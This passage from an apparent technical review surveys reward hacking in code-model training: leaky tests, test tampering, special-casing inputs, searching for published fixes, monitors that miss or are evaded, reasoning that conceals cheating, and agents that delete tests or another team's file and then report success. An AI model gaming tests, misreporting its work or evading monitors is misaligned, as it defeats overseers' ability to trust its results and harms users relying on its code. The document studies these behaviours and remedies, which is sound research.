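The two-test suite for `median` is in between. It rewards a specific mistake every time, but the mistake is honest. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026), who was not involved in the SWE-Gym study, tested how such errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the criteria for success before collecting the results.

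Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and each run had 400 updates. Zhang then scored all the models with the extra tests on 292 problems they had not trained on.

The models trained with the stronger tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. That was well within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the leaky tests harmless. Both sets of models improved on the starting model by roughly two to three points on MBPP and less on HumanEval+, so the small gap does not mean that training failed.

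During training, however, the leaky tests made the model look much better than it was. Its reward was 8.37 points higher than that of the model trained with the stronger tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.57% were truly wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. One MBPP task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string, but its reference solution has a bug, so 48 of its 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. The study therefore compared tests with many false positives to tests with some false negatives.

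In 11.9% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the update from those groups went entirely in the wrong direction. The leaky tests rewarded these mistakes but did not make them noticeably more frequent. False positives made up 14.5% of the model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model had already made most of the same common mistakes.

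Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found similar patterns in where the false positives occurred. In runs twice as long, Zhang found no increase in groups whose passing programs were all false positives, though the check could easily have missed a modest rise for one of the two models. In one possible sign of harm, the leaky tests lowered the Qwen model's score by 1.60 points on unseen problems whose original tests were also leaky. But Zhang found this after seeing the data, five problems accounted for most of it, and one of the other models showed the opposite effect.

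The results cover short functions, models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and at most 800 updates. They do not rule out harm in larger models trained for longer.

### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of wrong verdicts on whole software projects. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks:

- **Original:** tasks from SWE-Gym with their own issues and tests.
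- **Filtered:** the same, but with the 77 tasks that the model never solved replaced by tasks it sometimes solved.
- **Audited:** tasks that passed the audit for false negatives, matched to the original set in difficulty.
- **Audited with stronger tests:** the audited set, with new tests against false positives on 143 of its tasks.

Each set had three training runs. The table gives the average percentage of unseen tasks solved on the first attempt.

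| Training set | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Filtered | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited with stronger tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks gave better results than the original ones, by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every audited run gained more than every original run. The two sets differ in 198 tasks, so the gain could come from removing bad tasks, adding their replacements, or both. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether repair works better than removal.

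Dropping the tasks that the model never solves is common practice, but it did not help overall. Tasks with false negatives that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the original set's groups, but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, which are the only groups GRPO learns from. These tasks wasted computation but did little other damage. The filter left in the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which made up 19.5% of the groups with mixed rewards, so the model still learned from them.

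One task from the data library pandas is to add a warning when someone uses an outdated feature. The issue doesn't give the wording, but a hidden test requires the exact sentence from the original fix. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two used the right sentence and passed, while four others failed only that test. The training update therefore favoured wording that the model had no way to know.

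The results for false positives were different. Of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% were uncertain. Stronger tests caught about a quarter of the false positives, but training with them had no detectable effect on the scores. On the tasks that had them, the stronger tests lowered the reward during training by 13 points. Most of that drop came from stricter grading, since the model trained without these tests lost about as much reward when its patches were regraded with them.

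This null result is weak evidence that false positives are harmless. The new tests missed most of the wrong patches, and the benchmarks used their own tests to score the models. If those tests also accept wrong patches, a model that writes fewer wrong patches may not score higher.

Liu and colleagues did find a benefit from stronger tests when they trained only on tasks whose original tests they had found too weak. They report that the new tests lowered the model's scores on its training tasks but raised them on unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests for only about a quarter of their tasks, which may explain the difference. But Liu and colleagues relied on single runs, and results can differ by several points between runs of the same method.

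In June 2026, the Qwen team tested a broader quality filter in *The Verification Horizon*. An agent explores each task's project and tests, then judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Compared with human labels, the agent's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was over 90 for clear instructions but at best 81 for matching tests. As in SWE-Gym, the tasks that a model never solved were much more often of low quality.

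The team then trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. The training curves were higher with the filter on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, but about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removes both tasks with vague instructions and tasks with faulty tests, so the gain cannot be attributed to removing either kind alone. The gain is in the same direction as the SWE-Gym result, which came from a more careful comparison.

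### Comparing the harm with the formula

The formula predicts that false positives are rare among the passing patches for easy tasks and common among those for hard ones. With α = 5% and β = 0 again, 37% of the passing patches should be wrong if one attempt in eight passes, and fewer than 1% if seven in eight pass.

Zhang and colleagues found no such fall. Between 19% and 36% of the model's passing patches were wrong, whether it passed a task once or nearly every time. To match these figures, the formula would need an α of at most 5% on tasks the model passed once in eight attempts, and at least 57% on tasks it passed seven times. This is probably because weak tests raise the pass rate, so some tasks look easy only because almost any patch passes their tests. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but no single value of α fits these tasks, and the observed pass rate is a poor substitute for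 the true solve rate.

The measured harm also does not follow the share of rewarded programs that are wrong. The clearest gain, 2.4 to 2.7 points, came from an audit for false negatives, which affect the formula's result only mildly unless the task is hard. In the pandas example, both rewarded patches did what the issue asked. If they were otherwise correct, the formula would give the group a score of 100%, even though training on it taught the model an arbitrary sentence. The formula has no term for correct programs that are denied a reward because of an irrelevant detail.

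The formula predicts how often false positives make the reward wrong better than it predicts their effect on the trained model. In the MBPP experiment, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, yet training on the stronger tests gained only 0.20 points. None of these experiments reported separate results for problems that a model solves only a few percent of the time, where the formula predicts the most wrong rewards. In the MBPP experiment, the starting model never solved 17 of the 20 unseen problems with the leakiest tests, as judged by the stronger tests, so the scores could hardly have fallen even if training had done harm.

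## Passing the tests without doing the task

Most of the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment were real attempts at the task that passed because the tests were weak. A model can also pass tests in a way unrelated to the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

A program can special-case its tests, for example by checking for the list [5, 1, 3] and returning a stored 3. An agent with access to the test files can change or delete a failing test, or interfere with the program that runs the tests and reports the result. An agent working on a real library can also look for the developers' published fix and copy it. A copied fix is usually correct, so no test of the finished code can detect the copying.

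### How a rare shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose honest attempts at a task always fail the tests, but 2% of rollouts take a shortcut that always passes. A group of 16 rollouts then contains at least one shortcut about 28% of the time. If it contains exactly one, GRPO gives that rollout the same large advantage it would give a single correct solution. The update makes every step of the rollout more likely, including the decision to look for a way around the task.

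Let h be the share of rollouts that take the shortcut, s the shortcut's pass rate and p the pass rate of honest work. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of taking the shortcut, and the average update changes that parameter in proportion to

h(1 − h)(s − p).

The sign depends only on s − p, so a shortcut spreads wherever it passes more often than honest work, which is most likely on the tasks the model finds hardest. The factor h(1 − h) is about 0.01 when 1% of rollouts take the shortcut and 0.25 when half do, so growth is slow at first and then speeds up. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives rare shortcuts a relatively larger push. Because the model uses the same parameters for every task, a shortcut learned on hard tasks can appear on others.

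Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, recorded this growth in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with GRPO on 1,461 contest problems, using a test program that the submitted code could manipulate. They audited the results with a stricter evaluator that called the function directly and compared its answers, but they did not use this evaluator to give rewards.

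When the prompt described the loopholes, the pass rate on the leaky tests rose for all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. In a second version, the prompt did not mention cheating, but the models had earlier trained on synthetic documents about the testing tools. All four still learned to cheat. The strict evaluator could also be cheated, since the two Qwen models passed it mainly by hard-coding answers.

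In both versions the researchers gave the model knowledge of the loopholes, so the experiment is better evidence of how training makes a model use a known trick more often than of how a model discovers one. But documentation for test tools is public, and most code models have probably been trained on some of it.

### Which shortcuts pay

For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team reviewed rollouts by a Qwen-Turbo model on its software training tasks. The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and turned off network access for tasks that did not need it.

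| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the scoring program | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving solution material | 4.32% | 72.34% |
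| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Retrieving solution material was uncommon, but it raised the chance of passing by about 12 percentage points, so by the formula above, training should make it more common. Tampering with the tests or the scoring program was associated with a lower pass rate, which the team interprets as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the advantage of tampering.

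The table does not establish that a shortcut earns no extra reward, because it pools all tasks, while GRPO compares rollouts on the same task. If agents tamper mainly when they are stuck, the rollouts with tampering come mostly from hard tasks, where a pass rate of 47% could still be well above what honest work achieves.

### Training with a behaviour monitor

The Qwen team then added a monitor to reinforcement learning. It checks the whole rollout, including the agent's commands, network requests and opened files, against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. Training penalizes the tokens involved in a match. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new rollouts, focusing on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

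The table compares training with and without the monitor. Its figures are averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of rollouts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed and not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
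| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, because it scored almost eight points higher. During that model's training, the pass rate could stay high even as the share of unflagged passes fell sharply.

The 20-point rise in unflagged passes seems to come from the monitored model working honestly on many more tasks, rather than from greater skill. Among unflagged rollouts alone, about 65% passed without the monitor and about 61% with it. The comparison is rough, because the unmonitored model may have worked honestly mainly on the easier tasks.

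More seriously, the team used the same monitor to train the model and to decide which passes were clean. A model would therefore score well whether it gave up shortcuts or switched to ones missing from the list. Penalizing the visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide it. The fall in total passes is mildly reassuring, since a model that had only switched to undetected shortcuts might have kept its old pass rate. A stronger check would be to have people read a random sample of the unflagged passes, or to run both models where no answer is available for them to find.

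Other groups have at least partly separated the measurement from the monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its automated monitor for cheating on cybersecurity tasks against examples people had found by hand, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them. This gives reliable counts for the planted shortcuts, though an agent may also find others.

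### Looking for a fix that is not there

A model may still search for the answer after it has been removed from the environment. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The sandbox had no network access, and the projects' histories held no later commits. The agents could read the code and propose a fix but could not edit anything.

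Most models looked for the answer anyway, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history for later changes, then its internal storage for deleted ones, and finally the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The table shows the number of FFmpeg and LLVM tasks on which a model searched for the answer in at least one run.

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 10 |
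|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

These counts leave out searches of installed packages on one task about a build failure, because Gui considers them ordinary engineering there. The counts may still include some innocent behaviour, since a programmer can have good reasons to list a machine's libraries. Gui does not present the results as a ranking.

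Task difficulty clearly affected whether models searched for the answer. Two of the 20 tasks were to correct a malformed email address and to add a missing file type. No model, except possibly the most persistent, would need help with these, and none searched for the answer. On a much harder Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project. It looked in several places, found nothing and went back to its own plan.

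Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked their answers. This would explain why different models search in similar ways, and why they keep searching in an environment where they never succeed. But Gui did not compare models before and after such training, so the searches could also come from general knowledge of how benchmarks work. Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a capable coding model doesn't have to behave this way.

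### Tests that contradict the task

An agent's purpose can be unclear from its commands. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) remove most of this doubt in *ImpossibleBench*. They change the tests of existing benchmark tasks to conflict with the task description, and tell the agent to follow the description and stop if the tests are wrong. An agent that follows these instructions cannot pass, so any pass counts as cheating.

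For `median`, they could change the expected answer for [5, 1, 3] from 3 to 4, which they call a one-off change. Or they could keep the original test and add a second one that expects 4, so the tests contradict each other. No correct function can pass in either case. An agent can pass only by altering the tests, special-casing the input, returning an object that compares equal to anything, or tracking earlier calls to return 3 the first time and 4 the second.

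The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in a one-off and a contradictory version. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original fix nor an empty patch could pass the changed tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the contradictory ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%.

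The models also cheated in different ways. On those contradictory tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder altered the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods. In one GPT-5 solution, an error code counted as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different expected values.

A model that passes a one-off task may be mistakenly relying on the tests rather than deliberately cheating. Tests in real training collections often require details that the issue leaves out, so the model may have learned to treat the tests as the better guide. This explanation fits the contradictory tasks less well, because no reading of the description satisfies both tests.

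Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, which seems to conflict with Gui's result. The likely reason is that every task in ImpossibleBench is unsolvable, so a model that quickly understands an easy task has more time left to find a way past the tests. In Gui's experiment, the model could solve the task instead.

### How often current models cheat

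The ImpossibleBench figures describe 2025 models in situations designed to encourage cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

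| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test covers more than code. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The rates therefore do not show how often each model would cheat on unit tests, and the lower rates for some developers cannot be compared with the ImpossibleBench rates. They show that models released within weeks of each other can differ greatly in how often they cheat.

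The problem appears to be less common in real use but still present. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. One agent that was asked to convert a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work, then reported that the conversion was complete. In other sessions, an agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

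### What the habit does beyond coding

Training that rewards a model for cheating on tests may also change how the model behaves elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or the prompt, and then trained it on real coding environments that could be cheated in those ways.

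The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. Anthropic calls this technique inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that pre-training text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to break the rules becomes more like a generally dishonest character. On this account, cheating with permission doesn't have the same effect because it doesn't break the rules.

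The wording of the prompt has less effect on the cheating itself. Hu and colleagues tried five prompts, ranging from one that asked for cheating to one that prohibited it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it in any of the four models. They also made the models' written reasoning less reliable, since it often left out the cheating or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the methods as cheating when asked, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

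Forbidding cheating during training may therefore be worse than not forbidding it if the reward still favours cheating. The model cheats a little less but learns to cheat against instructions, which inoculation prompting avoids. No experiment has settled this trade-off, because Hu and colleagues measured cheating rather than broader misconduct.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching a model values beforehand could protect it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution of five rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating.

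Without the constitution, the model's cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during about a quarter of the training did not help. On short written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, however, they still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

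Several of their results were null or nearly null. Severe, broad misalignment of the type Anthropic reported stayed near zero, although the models took harmful actions slightly more often in one test of agents. One model lied more, but it also lied more after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, so the cheating may not have been the cause. Including reasons for the constitution's rules also made little difference.

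These null results limit Anthropic's finding more than they contradict it. Khursheed and colleagues changed only a small set of added weights in one 20-billion-parameter model that had already been through safety training, whereas Anthropic began with a pre-trained model. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Jose and Stastny in which documents that described cheating as acceptable failed to prevent the wider misalignment. Permission to cheat may therefore need to be in the prompt while the model is being rewarded.

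Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to reduce cheating. Hu and colleagues found large differences between models. After seeing ten examples from a small model that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the method in 84.9% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

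### Comparing the remedies

**Sealed environments** have the clearest rationale, because a shortcut that cannot succeed earns no reward. Removing later commits and blocking the network keeps published fixes out of reach even if the model looks for them. However, Gui's results show that a model already in the habit of searching for fixes still does so, and the search may succeed on a real workstation. Gui did not test whether training in a sealed environment makes the habit fade.

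**Hidden tests** also work well against cheating that depends on seeing or changing the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks. Read-only access stopped models that mainly edit tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but left special-casing possible. Most training on software projects already hides the final tests, but an agent may still find the published fix.

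**Changing the instructions** produced the largest single improvement, but also some of the least dependable ones. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, a strict prompt that told the model to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks with the same prompt. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

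*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a similar pattern in 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

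Letting a model report a faulty task and stop immediately can reduce cheating more than adding another prohibition. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

**Monitors** have the strongest results in training, based on the Qwen experiment, but independent tests of how well they detect cheating are less encouraging. Language models that read transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on its SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting that the task had asked it to replace, and justified this as "backward compatibility".

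Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably reveal cheating. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with synthetic documents, the reasoning omitted or disguised about 30% of the cheating by the two Qwen models and nearly all of it by the Llama and Gemma models, though training had not rewarded concealment. Khursheed and colleagues found that, on SWE-bench tasks, three monitors caught fewer cheats by the models with a constitution, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

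Reviewing the finished code is another option. Hu and colleagues had either the coding agent or a separate agent check each program before submission, and both methods let fewer cheats through. But the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so using their verdicts as a training reward would replace some false positives with false negatives.

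## Better tests and other judges

A model that never cheats can still pass every test with code that nobody would want to keep. This version of `median` returns the right answer for all four lists in the opening section:

```python
def median(a):
    b = a[:]
    for i in range(len(b)):
        for j in range(len(b) - 1):
            if b[j] > b[j + 1]:
                b[j], b[j + 1] = b[j + 1], b[j]
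    n = len(b)
    return (b[(n - 1)//2] + b[n//2]) / 2
```

The code sorts by swapping neighbours, which takes about a trillion comparisons for a list of a million numbers. Python's own sort needs about 20 million. The variable names are uninformative, and a maintainer would ask why the code does not call `sorted`. Tests can miss security flaws too. If a web page used Python's `eval` to turn a visitor's text into a list, the tests would still pass, but any visitor could run code on the server.

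Such tests miss more of what people want on some tasks than on others. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team drew up checklists for 671 web development tasks, with about 26 items per task. Only 37.7% of the items concerned what the page does. Another 35.5% concerned appearance, layout and ease of use, and most of the rest concerned content. These shares do not measure how often working pages fail the other items. They also come from web pages, where appearance matters far more than in a statistics library.

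Developers can respond by writing better tests, or by adding a judge that looks at more than test results.

### What makes a test useful

A useful test accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones. The table compares four tests on a correct `median`, the faulty version that doesn't sort its input, and a function that always returns 0.

| Test | Correct | Forgets to sort | Always returns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
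| `median([5, 1, 3])` | pass | pass | pass |
| `assert median([3]) == 3` | pass | pass | fail |
| `assert median([5, 1, 3]) == 3` | pass | fail | fail |
| `assert median([5, 1, 3]) == 1` | fail | pass | fail |

The first test has no assertion, so any program that does not crash passes it. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a program is correct. Yet the test runs every line of the faulty function, so it would score 100% for coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute.

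For this reason, *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin et al., 2026) warns against relying on coverage. A better measure is mutation testing, which inserts small faults into a working program and counts how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, the tests catch. Deleting the sort from a correct `median` creates a mutant that the third test catches and the first two miss.

### One model as coder and tester

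In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train one model to write both programs and tests. In their method, CURE, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and every program is run on every test. CURE also runs the programs on trusted tests that come with the problem, and counts a program as correct if it passes them all.

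A generated test that accepts every correct program earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it accepts. On the three programs in the table, the four tests would score 0, 1, 2 and −1.

A simpler reward would give the same score to every test that accepts all the correct programs, so a test with no assertion would score as high as the best one. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model with this simpler reward, and wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests it wrote, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

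Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained on 4,500 contest problems. Across five benchmarks, the share of generated tests that were valid rose by an average of 37.8 points, and the share of problems solved with one program rose by 5.3 points. When the models wrote 16 programs and submitted the one that passed the most generated tests, the share of problems solved rose by 9.0 points.

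The coder's reward comes only from the trusted tests, so colluding with the tester would not increase it. For the same reason, the 5.3-point gain could come largely from ordinary reinforcement learning. Another experiment gives better evidence that generated tests can replace trusted ones. A 4-billion-parameter tester supplied all the tests for training a separate 14-billion-parameter model, which improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The tester had learned from trusted tests, so the method reduces the need for them but still requires some.

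CURE's tester reads the problem but not the program it tests. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bug that such a tester can miss. The task is to find how far each street lantern must shine to light a whole street. One program checks the gaps between lanterns and the far end of the street but not the near end. A tester that reads the code can expose the mistake by putting all the lanterns at the far end, while a tester that sees only the problem would have to find such a case by chance.

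### A coder and a tester with opposed rewards

Letting the tester read the code creates a new risk if the same model writes both the code and the tests. It could write easy tests for its own programs and gain more reward from passing them than it loses for weak testing. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two separate models. The coder gets more reward when its program passes, and the tester gets more when the program fails.

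With only that reward, the tester could win by demanding impossible answers, such as a median of 99 for [5, 1, 3]. Code-A1 prevents this by running every test input through a reference solution:

1. The coder writes several programs for a problem.
2. For each program, the tester reads the code and writes sets of five assertions.
3. The trainer runs the reference solution on each input. It discards inputs that crash and replaces any wrong expected answer with the correct one.
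4. The trainer runs the program on the new tests and on a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs failed.

The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the old and new tests. The tester's reward is

R = ½ · V + ½ · (P_old − P_new + 1)/2,

where V is the fraction of its tests that were valid as written, and P_old and P_new are the program's pass rates on the old and new tests. If four of the five tests are valid and the program passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, the tester earns 0.75 and the coder 0.6. Removing V from the reward made training unstable, while rewarding only V led to trivial tests.

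One program had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero. It passed the dataset's own tests but mishandled repeated numbers, and the tester learned to try lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

The table gives average scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench for Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| GRPO on the dataset's own tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
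| One model in both roles, without reading the code | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 beats the dataset's own tests by one point or less. The problems come from KodCode, a synthetic collection whose tests were generated and checked automatically, although the paper calls those tests human-annotated. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how Code-A1 would do against careful human tests. Reading the code did help, as the smallest model's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00 without it.

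Tang and colleagues prevent collusion without using separate models. They use one model both to repair programs and to write tests after reading them, but they train the two roles in separate stages. The model gets no reward for a test unless the test's expected answer matches the reference solution's output. When the model later repairs a program in response to such a test, hidden trusted tests determine the reward, so writing an easy test doesn't help it.

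A reference solution rules out impossible tests only if it is correct, and the reference solution for the MBPP task about capital letters was wrong.

### Agents that test their own patches

An agent in a real project often has to write its own test to check a patch, and both may be based on the same misunderstanding of the issue. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* describes how to train a model to write more demanding tests. For each issue, the model writes a patch and a test. A program and a separate frozen model then create faulty variants of the patch. The trainer keeps the variants that fail the project's real tests and adds the model's own failed patches for the same issue.

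The new test earns credit for the fraction of these wrong patches that it catches, with a bonus of 0.5 for catching them all. A crash does not count as a catch. The test loses 0.5 if it accepts the model's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is right. A correct patch earns 3 points, and all the other terms together can change the reward by at most 2.6, so a rollout with a wrong patch can never outscore one with a correct patch, however good its test.

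The typical test went from 42 lines and no assertions before training to 33 lines and 11 assertions afterwards. The table shows how the tests did on a fixed set of patches.

| Training | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning for correct patches only | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the test reward | 87.4% | 80.0% |

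About a third of the improvement in rejecting wrong patches came from ordinary reinforcement learning, without any reward for tests. By the formula in the section on wrong verdicts, passing the test multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 2.7 after fine-tuning and by 6.3 after the full training. If one patch in ten is correct before testing, about 41% of the patches accepted after the full training would be correct. The paper reports a precision of 41.7%, so most accepted patches were still wrong.

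The tests were best at catching the kinds of fault used in training. They rejected 91.0% of mutants made with familiar edits but 74.0% of wrong patches that other models had written as real attempts at a fix. With fine-tuning alone, the tests rejected about 62% of those patches, so part of the skill carried over. The better tests also helped when the original model wrote the patches and the trained one only checked them, raising the share of issues solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

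### Reward models that never run the code

A reward model is a neural network that reads a problem and a program and returns a score. Once trained, it needs no sandbox or tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one from the by-products of ordinary test-based training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 24,000 contest problems and kept the programs it wrote during training. They used programs that passed every test as good examples, and programs that failed any test or were written for other problems as bad examples.

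The reward model learns from pairs of programs, one good and one bad. If it gives the good program a score of r⁺ and the bad one r⁻, the probability it assigns to the correct ranking is 1/(1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻)), and training raises this probability. When the good program scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88%.

Such a model can give a high score to plausible code that does not parse. CodeScaler therefore checks the syntax first, gives invalid programs a score of 0, and converts all other scores to positive numbers.

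Zhu and colleagues then trained new models on the same 24,000 problems using different rewards. The table shows the percentage of correct programs, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Unit tests, binary | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| SkyworkRM, a general reward model | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code | 33.19 | 38.17 |
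| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Only CodeScaler outperformed the tests. AceCodeRM comes from *ACECODER* (2025), which sampled 16 programs per question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. Zhu and colleagues found that this looser rule produced a worse reward model, which makes sense because many programs with one serious bug pass that many tests.

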